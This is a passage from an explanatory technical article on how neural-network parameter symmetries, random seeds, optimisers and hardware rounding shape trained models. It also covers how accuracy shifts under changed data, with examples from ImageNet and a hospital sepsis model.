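so U can mix the columns of Q freely if K changes to match. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, describe a theorem that these mixings and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of a plain attention layer, provided that the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QKᵀ.

Many current models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between Q and Kᵀ that depends on how far apart two tokens are. U must then commute with every such rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that this shrinks the symmetry group. For a head with 64 columns, U goes from 4,096 free entries to 64, but the symmetry between V and O is unaffected. When several heads share the same K and V, as in grouped-query attention, they must also share the same mixing matrices, according to *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation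 Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026).

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the parameters have "meaning" in some plain multi-head networks. This is plausible as a count of degrees of freedom, because the free mixing accounts for only one-sixteenth of the parameters in a plain attention layer with eight heads of the usual size. But the freedom is spread over all the entries of the four matrices, so the estimate does not mean that a reader could interpret 90% of the individual weights.

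These results are about single layers. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) calls the identifiability of deep networks with standard attention an open problem. However, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under standard conditions, if two models give identical output scores through a linear final layer, an invertible linear map (plus a constant shift if there are biases) turns one model's last hidden values into the other's. So one coordinate in the first model may correspond to a mixture of all the coordinates in the second.

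### Git Re-Basin

Two separately trained networks will rarely compute exactly the same function, so researchers need a test for whether they are nearly the same up to symmetry. The usual one follows the straight line between the two sets of weights and measures the loss barrier,

B = max over t from 0 to 1 of { L((1−t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1−t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)] }.

For the original and swapped networks above, the network at position t outputs (1 − 2t)²x. At t = 1/4 the output is x/4, and at the midpoint it is 0, so the barrier under squared loss is the average of x². Undoing the swap removes the barrier. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and co-authors conjectured that reordering would remove the barrier between most networks that ordinary training produces.

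Ainsworth and colleagues tested this with three ways of aligning network B to network A. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. Weight matching uses no data and searches for the ordering of B's units that brings its weights as close as possible to A's. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm solves one layer at a time with the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This took 33 seconds on ResNet50. The third method trains the ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks' weights, which gave the best results but took far more computation.

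All three methods removed the barrier for small networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, weight matching produced the first zero-barrier line between two independently trained ResNets, both ResNet20 networks with 32 times the usual width. A barrier remained at normal width. For ResNet50 on the much larger ImageNet, alignment cut the barrier by 67%, and the averaged network classified 51% of pictures correctly.

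Alignment also worked for networks trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues split a set of pictures in 100 classes, then trained one network mostly on the first 50 classes and another mostly on the last 50. After alignment, averaging the two networks' weights gave a network with a lower test loss than either, though it did not match a network trained on all the data.

The method failed early in training, on narrow networks and at some learning rates. A failure does not refute the conjecture, because nobody can check all the orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues did, however, construct two networks that no reordering can connect. Each has two hidden layers of two ReLU units and must decide whether a point in the square from −1 to 1 has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B does the opposite. Working through their weights shows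 that both output

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

everywhere in the square, and classify a point as positive when this is at least 0. But there are only four ways to reorder B's units, and all four leave a barrier. Without reordering, the midpoint network outputs −1 for every point. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that zero barriers result from how networks are trained, since the architecture also allows solutions like these.

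### How much of the difference symmetry explains

Later work extended the result to other networks, but transformers (the architecture built on attention layers) needed more than reordering. In many transformers, the layers communicate through a list of numbers per token, called the residual stream, and the model can rotate this list without changing its function if all the connected matrices rotate too. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, included such rotations when they aligned small image models and a six-layer language model in the style of GPT-2. They measured these loss barriers:

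| Alignment | Images, 10 classes | Images, 100 classes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Trained alignment, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained alignment with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, a barrier of 0.41 means that the worst network on the line assigns the correct next token, on a geometric average, about two-thirds of the probability the token would otherwise get. Without alignment, the fraction is about 1%.

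Alignment can fail on larger datasets. Tran and colleagues gave parts of a transformer new random values and retrained only those parts. When they replaced just the first attention layer, alignment reliably removed the barrier between runs. When they replaced the whole model, alignment removed the barrier only on small datasets and failed on ImageNet and three large collections of text. They suggest that larger models and datasets may make the loss too complex for straight connections. Their procedure may also have failed because it aligns attention heads and the units between attention layers but does not search for the rotations that helped Theus and colleagues. Tran and colleagues warn that without a full list of a deep model's symmetries, it is very hard to show that no connection exists.

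A zero barrier is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without aligning them. For ResNet20 at 32 times the usual width, the averaged network lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy without alignment and 5.1 with weight matching, a difference within the variation between trials. Randomly shuffling the units also did little harm.

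For example, suppose network A computes f_A using only the first half of its hidden units, and network B computes f_B using only the second half. Averaging their weights halves every incoming and outgoing weight, so the merged network outputs (f_A + f_B)/4. Apart from the scale, which Ito and colleagues correct with one extra number, this is the average of the two networks' outputs, and it can be as accurate as either network even if f_A and f_B are quite different functions. Ito and colleagues found that real wide networks come close to this behaviour, in part because regularisation leaves each network using few of the directions available to it. The zero barrier for the wide ResNet20 therefore doesn't prove that the two runs had learned the same function with their hidden units in a different order.

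Symmetry cannot explain why two training runs make different predictions. Reordering, rescaling and rotation leave every output unchanged, so if the runs classify the same picture differently, aligning their weights with these operations will not make them agree.

### Networks built without the symmetry

Some researchers change the architecture so that units are no longer interchangeable. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, describe several such designs with one formula,

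W_eff = F + D ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Training sets W, while F and D are part of the architecture and stay the same in every run. In the version by Derek Lim and co-authors, a different subset of each unit's incoming weights has fixed random values. If these constants give each unit the same role in every run, two trained networks can be averaged without alignment, and it makes sense to compare a weight in one with the same weight in the other.

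The symmetry can persist in practice even when the architecture formally rules it out, because a unit with no connection to one pixel may be able to recover its value from neighbouring pixels. Bürgin and colleagues illustrate this with inputs of the form (p, εp, q, εq), where unit 1 receives only the first and last entries and unit 2 only the middle two. To respond to q, unit 1 needs a weight of 1/ε, while unit 2 needs a weight of 1. With ε = 0.01, unit 1 would need a weight of 100, so training that favours small weights will make unit 2 respond to q in every run. With ε = 1, either unit can respond to p or q with a weight of 1, so which unit responds to which depends on the seed, even though the architecture has no exact symmetry.

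Large fixed weights make the roles more stable, but they also limit what the network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the fixed part dominates, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one whose hidden layer is random and untrained, and cannot approximate certain functions well.

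## How initialisation, data order and optimiser change the trained network

Two training runs that differ only in their seeds usually produce networks that compute different functions as well as having different weights. This happens because a neural network's loss has many minima, and the one a run approaches depends on the initial weights and the updates made during training.

### Convex and non-convex losses

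Suppose two runs of gradient descent follow the same loss with a single parameter, and a small gap d separates their parameter values. One step changes the gap to about

d_new = (1 − ηh) d,

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, the second derivative of the loss. In least-squares regression, h is positive and constant. For L(θ) = (θ − 1)², h is 2, so with η = 0.05 the gap shrinks by 10% per step. After 100 steps less than 0.003% of it is left, and the starting point no longer matters.

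The loss L(θ) = (θ² − 1)² is not convex. It has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature h is −4 and the gap between two nearby runs grows by 20% per step. Runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end at 1 and −1 respectively, 1,000 times as far apart as they started.

The learning rate can decide the outcome too. From θ = 2, a rate of 0.05 takes the first step to 0.8, and the run ends at 1. A rate of 0.1 takes the first step to −0.4, and the run ends at −1. The order of the data can also decide the outcome. Suppose the same loss is the average over two examples, whose losses are (θ² − 1)² − θ and (θ² − 1)² + θ. A run starts at 0 and trains on one example at a time with η = 0.05. If the example with −θ comes first in every pass, the run ends near 1. If the other example comes first, it ends near −1.

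A convex loss removes this dependence only if it has a single minimum. The loss in the thermometer example was convex, but every pair of weights that added up to 4 was a minimum, so the initial weights still affected the result.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) recall in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that many researchers once doubted neural networks altogether because they feared bad minima. In practice, large networks trained in standard ways have since reliably reached good accuracy. Researchers have paid less attention to how the good minima differ from one another.

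### Changing a single weight

Runs with different seeds differ in all their initial weights and all their batches, so comparing them does not show how small a difference is enough to produce different trained networks. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues tested one small difference at a time. They trained a network for t steps, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training with the same batches in the same order, the same data augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change in weights, the copies stayed identical, so any difference at the end came from that change. In earlier experiments, Jonathan Frankle and co-authors had trained two copies of a network on different batches from step t onwards, which adds a new disturbance at every step.

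The change was either an extra gradient step on a random batch, rescaled to a chosen size, or random noise shaped like the initial weights. Kwok and colleagues express its size as a percentage of the size of the initial weights. They compared the finished copies by

- the straight-line distance between their weights,
- the loss barrier between them,
- the loss barrier after weight matching had reordered the units of one copy, and
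- angular CKA, which runs 1,000 inputs through both networks and compares the outputs of their last blocks, giving 0 for perfectly similar representations and π/2 for dissimilar ones.

The main experiments used ResNet-20, an image classifier with about a million weights, which reached 89% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 25,000 steps. A change of 0.01% at initialisation reliably produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied the change to fewer and fewer weights and found that changing a single weight was enough.

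This sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. After the halfway point, only very large changes, of 10%, produced any barrier.

Weight matching did not lower the barriers, and Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions. A better alignment method might still find a connection. But weight matching does lower the barrier between many networks with unrelated initial weights, so its failure on copies with nearly identical initial weights supports their conclusion. Two other results also support it. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar representations, as measured by angular CKA, and averaging the outputs of two copies improved accuracy more when their representations were less similar.

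In the experiments, neither the distance between copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, although the formula for d suggests that the distance might. Kwok and colleagues do not explain the actual growth rates.

Some setups are less sensitive. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start (a longer warm-up) lowered the barriers, and so did using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two helped more than either alone but did not remove the barriers for changes made at initialisation. The optimiser Adam made training more sensitive than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps computed on random batches of data. The paper is inconsistent about batch size and weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at every step). Its main text lists larger batches as stabilising and weight decay as destabilising, but its appendix reports the opposite for both.

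### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and continues on a new task. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures in 100 classes and fine-tuned them on pictures in ten, then did the same in the other direction. For changes made at the start of fine-tuning from a late checkpoint, they report these values:

| Fine-tuning | Size of change | Final distance between weights | Loss barrier |
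|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes to 10 | 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 100 classes to 10 | 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |
| 10 classes to 100 | 0.001% | 68.0 | 0.00 |
| 10 classes to 100 | 1% | 70.7 | 0.01 |

The weights of the two copies moved well apart, but the loss stayed low along the line between them. Making the change 1,000 times larger increased the final distance by only 3% to 4%. The distance between two runs is therefore weak evidence of whether they have reached different minima.

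More pretraining made these image networks more stable but made some language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on QNLI and RTE, two tests of inference between sentences. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on maths problems, and later checkpoints again gave higher barriers. They suggest that with long pretraining a model may overfit the pretraining text and become brittle.

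The evidence for that explanation is weak. Part of it is that, before fine-tuning, the last BERT checkpoint scored lower on QNLI than the first, with 44% accuracy against 54%. QNLI has two possible answers, so both scores are close to chance. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was the most accurate of the three despite its lower stability, with 91% against 84% for the first.

### Rounding on different hardware

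Two training runs with the same seed can end in different minima if their arithmetic differs slightly in the first few steps. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight by less than the hardware's rounding noise was enough to cause this. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing the initial parameters by a single bit led to very different final models.

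Much of the rounding noise comes from matrix multiplication, which adds up long lists of products. Software libraries have many routines for this that split the sums into blocks differently, so the rounding can differ. The library selects a routine based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that repeated runs on one device typically give identical results, but that different chip designs are not guaranteed to use the same routine.

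The chips also differ in how they calculate. Nvidia's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, and the number of digits they keep varies between generations. For example, rounding 1.008 to three digits gives 1.01, while cutting it off gives 1.00. *Hawkeye* (2026) therefore separates differences caused by software, which can in principle keep the order of additions constant, from those built into the hardware.

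*Verde* (2025) describes a library that performs common operations in the same order on different hardware. Without such measures, two laboratories that train from scratch with the same code, data and seed but on different chips should expect their networks to have different weights and probably to compute somewhat different functions.

### Fifty runs of small language models

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate checkpoints, but only one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run trains for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed determines both the initial weights and how documents are shuffled and packed into batches, so these runs cannot separate the effects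 of initialisation and data order.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Individual answers were less so. Van der Wal and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement with the original seed, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end. If a test has four options per question and both runs pick each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means the two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

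Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model were outliers among the 50 runs. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and spread, and fitted a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers left one state too early, long before their accuracy dropped, and later fell back to previous states.

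The method is of little use as an early warning so far, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably. With all the steps, it explained 99% of the variation between the ten runs of the largest model, but the two outliers account for much of that variation. It explained 3% for the 160-million-parameter model, which had no outliers.

### Four phases of convergence

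Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied five of the ten seeds for each size. They compared the full probability distributions that two runs give for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over 4,662 tokens of text. The difference between runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
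|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Almost constant |
| 16 to 256 | Tokens by overall frequency, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens increasingly by context | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 to the end | Tokens by context, with better use of long contexts | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

Runs of the smallest models barely reconverge, and end training about as far apart as they began. The loss falls throughout training, even while the runs diverge sharply. For example, suppose two runs both give the right word a 50% chance in each of two contexts. If one run then improves on the first context and the other on the second, both losses fall, but the runs differ in both contexts.

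Training runs diverge most on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and agree much better on frequent tokens and function words such as "the". On rare tokens, the runs differ more at the end of training than at the start.

Van der Wal and colleagues call language modelling largely stable, while Fehlauer and colleagues stress how far runs diverge, on the same models. Both can be right because accuracy, chosen answers and probabilities are different things. Here are two imaginary pairs of runs that must choose between "cat" and "dog":

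| Run A (cat, dog) | Run B (cat, dog) | Same choice? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 90%, 10% | Yes | 0.31 |
| 51%, 49% | 49%, 51% | No | 0.0008 |

The first pair agrees perfectly by kappa but has a much larger divergence than the second. Fehlauer and colleagues give a similar example. Two untrained models both assign roughly equal probability to all tokens, so their divergence is small, but the small differences in probability between tokens in one model are unrelated to those in the other.

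The two studies also overlap more than their conclusions suggest, since kappa falls from 0.7 to 0.5 as the models learn to use context. It does not recover later, whereas the larger models' probabilities move closer together again.

The cause of the slow reconvergence is uncertain. Fehlauer and colleagues link it to induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, because these form at about the same time. But the learning rate also peaks at about step 2,000 and then falls, which could cause the reconvergence regardless of the induction heads. They acknowledge that the warm-up may affect their results.

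### How long the initial weights matter

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the random initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10, with ten seeds per setting. For batches of 128 pictures, the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales was:

| Training method | Gap in percentage points |
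|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on squared weights | 0.3 |
| SGD with a well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 |

With the slowest version of SGD, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all the networks got more than 99.5% of the training pictures right. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 made almost no difference.

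Das and colleagues conclude that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how long the initial scale matters. For weight decay of strength λ, for example, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ before the gradient changes it. After many steps, the part of the initial value that remains is about

e^(−λ Σ η), where Σ η is the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

With the learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ both at 0.01, weight decay leaves 0.7% of the initial weights' contribution after 50,000 steps, compared with 61% if η is 0.001. A higher learning rate also makes the steps noisier, which further reduces the influence of the initial weights. Larger batches reduce this noise by averaging over more examples.

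Even when a setup's accuracy does not depend on the initial scale, the trained network can still depend on the seed. Kwok and colleagues used a recipe close to SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, and in their experiments changing a single weight was enough to make two runs diverge, although both reached nearly the same accuracy. Adam also made accuracy less dependent on the initial scale in one study, but it made individual runs more sensitive in Kwok and colleagues' experiments.

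In larger language models, a deliberate change to the initial weights can have a lasting effect. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models for 500 steps on artificial sequences of matched brackets, then started ordinary pretraining from the resulting weights. The comparison runs started from random weights and were otherwise the same. For a model with 3 billion parameters, average scores on ten benchmarks were still 1.2 to 1.6 points higher after 100 billion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they were 1.0 point higher after 75.5 billion tokens.

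The type of artificial data mattered a lot. Training the 3-billion-parameter models first to remove duplicates from a list made them 7.2 points worse on average after 21 billion tokens, while 500 extra steps on ordinary text changed little. Most of these results come from one run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 7.2-point difference.

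### Optimisers

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner:

θ_new = θ_old − ηP∇L(θ_old).

In plain gradient descent, P does not change the gradient. In Adam, P is diagonal, so each weight has its own step size. In Shampoo, the step for one weight also depends on the gradients of other weights.

The two-thermometer example shows how P can determine which solution training reaches. The two weights always have equal gradients, so if training starts at (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent keeps the difference between them at 0.9 and ends at (2.45, 1.55). If P instead makes each step proportional to the size of the weight, the ratio stays at 10 to 1 and training ends at about (3.64, 0.36). Both models had the same data and initial weights, but when the second thermometer reads 15 and the first still reads 10, the model trained with plain gradient descent predicts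 47.75 megawatts and the other predicts 41.8.

Pascanu and colleagues argue that developers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they produce, whereas most research compares only their speed. One of their examples is an optimiser of the kind described above, which takes smaller steps for smaller weights. Small weights hardly move, so training tends to produce a network with a few large weights and many close to zero. Developers can remove the weights close to zero with little loss of accuracy.

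Pascanu and colleagues also trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, using SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo from the same initial weights. Averaged over ten seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best accuracy across all three tasks, mainly because they lost less of what they had learned on the earlier ones. Their hidden layer also used fewer independent directions to represent the pictures. The settings of each optimiser were tuned separately, so the comparison is between optimisers together with their settings. Pascanu and colleagues present their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

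They discuss two objections. The first is that a developer could get the same effects by rewriting the model's parameters. They accept this, but point out that a large pretrained model's architecture is already fixed, while the optimiser for fine-tuning can still be chosen. The second is that it would be better to let data decide which properties a solution has. They reply that every optimiser favours some solutions, whether or not anyone intends it to.

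In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose each step's direction. They trained four kinds of small network on images of handwritten digits, each from 75 random starting points per optimiser, and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. They then searched for curved paths of low loss between 300 randomly chosen pairs of solutions.

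In three of the four kinds of network, the paths between SGD solutions had lower loss peaks than the paths between quasi-Newton solutions. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Quasi-Newton weights were also more spread out. The quasi-Newton method reached much lower training loss than SGD, but mostly by overfitting. When Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its lowest test loss, the two optimisers did about equally well on test data.

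Yu and Morozov conclude that the choice of optimiser profoundly affects the solution. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of using curvature from the effect of removing random noise, because SGD used random batches of 64 images while the quasi-Newton method used the whole training set at every step. With early stopping, the weights from the two optimisers became hard to tell apart in two of the four networks.

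### Seed variation in larger models

Pretraining loss varies little between random seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. A loss difference of 0.008 means the typical probability given to the correct token differs by less than 1%.

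If the two sources were independent and their effects added up, the standard deviation with both would be about 0.0105. The lower figure fits the butterfly experiments, in which any small disturbance was enough to produce a different trained network and a second disturbance would add little. Five runs are too few to be sure, since a standard deviation estimated from five values is typically off by about a third.

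*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight random seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, was fairly stable, as was the loss on Wikipedia text.

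Fine-tuning also adds variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found a spread in scores roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error, which was ±3.4 percentage points for 1,000 questions. An apparent gain of five points from a new recipe could therefore be due to the seed alone. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds and found that some measures of human-like reasoning biases were near zero for one seed and much higher for another, while scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU varied less.

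Repeated pretraining runs are rare at larger scales. The largest set that van der Wal and colleagues list is ten 7-billion-parameter models, which Madaan and co-authors trained on 210 billion tokens each. The models' intermediate checkpoints are not public. In November 2026, *SPICE* (2026) still used one seed per pretraining experiment because of the cost, and cited several recent studies that did the same. Its models had at most 551 million parameters, about 1/3,000 as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

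## What happens to accuracy and agreement between models when the data change

In the seed experiments, the data stayed the same and the trained networks differed. In deployment, a developer usually fixes a model's parameters after training, and then the data change. Accuracy can fall substantially even when the new data look much like the old.

### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years improving image classifiers against the same ImageNet test pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They had crowd workers follow the original instructions for selecting correctly labelled pictures, and drew 10,000 from those that passed.

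Every classifier they tried did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points:

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts. Let S be the old test set, D the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ their new counterparts. If L is a classifier's error rate, then

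L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The last bracket is luck in drawing the new pictures. With 10,000 of them, it is unlikely to exceed one percentage point. The first bracket is the effect of tuning classifiers to the old test set, which many people suspected. But later classifiers had gone through more rounds of tuning, so on that explanation they should have lost more than earlier ones. They lost less. New accuracy approximately followed a straight line,

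new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a gain of ten points on the old pictures went with a gain of about eleven on the new ones.

The remaining explanation is the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions despite the effort to make them equal. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest candidate pictures. A small difference in which pictures passed the workers' selection may therefore have been enough to cause the whole drop. By one measure, the best classifier's drop in accuracy equalled about five years of progress in the field.

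### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic Systems released a logistic regression that calculates a sepsis risk score for hospital patients, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

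Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Outside researchers began publishing tests in 2021, and most of their results were worse. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

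Epic released a second version in 2022, based on decision trees, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. For each one they found the score at which alerts would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
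|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site. But the same score still means different things at different sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than 40% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than infections that begin in hospital, which are more common at Michigan and Oregon, the two specialist centres.

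All four health systems had fine-tuned the model before using it, so the study compares four sets of parameters and cannot show how well one fixed set performs across systems. The study may also slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because its definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version came into use. The unit of counting has a larger effect. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and if each score counts separately, instead of each visit counting once, the AUROC for sepsis at any time during the stay falls to between 0.72 and 0.83.

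As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### How much of a loss comes from each kind of shift

A model's accuracy can fall on new patients because more of them are of types the model always predicted poorly, which is a change in P(x), or because patients of the same type now have different outcomes, which is a change in P(y|x). These changes call for different responses, but the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which one occurred. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a way to measure how much of the drop in accuracy comes from each.

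Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on inputs of type x under the old relation between inputs and outputs, and R_Q(x) its average loss on them under the new relation. Comparing the two only makes sense for inputs that occur in both places, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, concentrated on such inputs:

s(x) is proportional to p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

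The change in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first term measures whether the shared inputs were already harder than the average old input. The second holds the inputs fixed and changes only P(y|x). The third measures how much worse the model does on inputs that are common in the new data but rare or absent in the old.

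Suppose a lender trained a model on equal numbers of young and middle-aged applicants, and now uses it on equal numbers of middle-aged and old applicants. Its error rate was 10% for the young and 20% for the middle-aged, or 15% overall. It is now 25% for the middle-aged and 40% for the old, or 32.5% overall. Only the middle-aged appear in both groups, so S consists of them, and the three terms are 20 − 15 = 5 points, 25 − 20 = 5 points and 32.5 − 25 = 7.5 points.

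Real inputs rarely fall neatly into three groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the old data or the new. Inputs that it rates about equally likely to have come from either are treated as shared, and they get the most weight in the calculation. The method needs true outputs from the new setting, but far fewer than training a new model there would require.

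They tried it on models that predict from US census records whether a person has a job. The figures are losses in percentage points:

| Training data and new data | Harder shared inputs | Changed P(y\|x) | New or rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| People up to 25 to the general population | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25 to the general population | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

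In the first row, Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out each person's level of education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. This missing input made the relation itself appear to change, as unrecorded soil quality did in the crop example. When they added education back and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. In the second row, the remedy was to collect data on older people.

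The split also depends on how the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use in satellite pictures, trained on pictures from before 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. Both lost about seven points of accuracy. For the network with ordinary training, nearly all of the loss came from changed inputs, as measured on the features in its last hidden layer. The other network's training pushed it towards features that look alike in both periods. It lost under two points from changed inputs and 5.3 points from a changed relation between features and labels.

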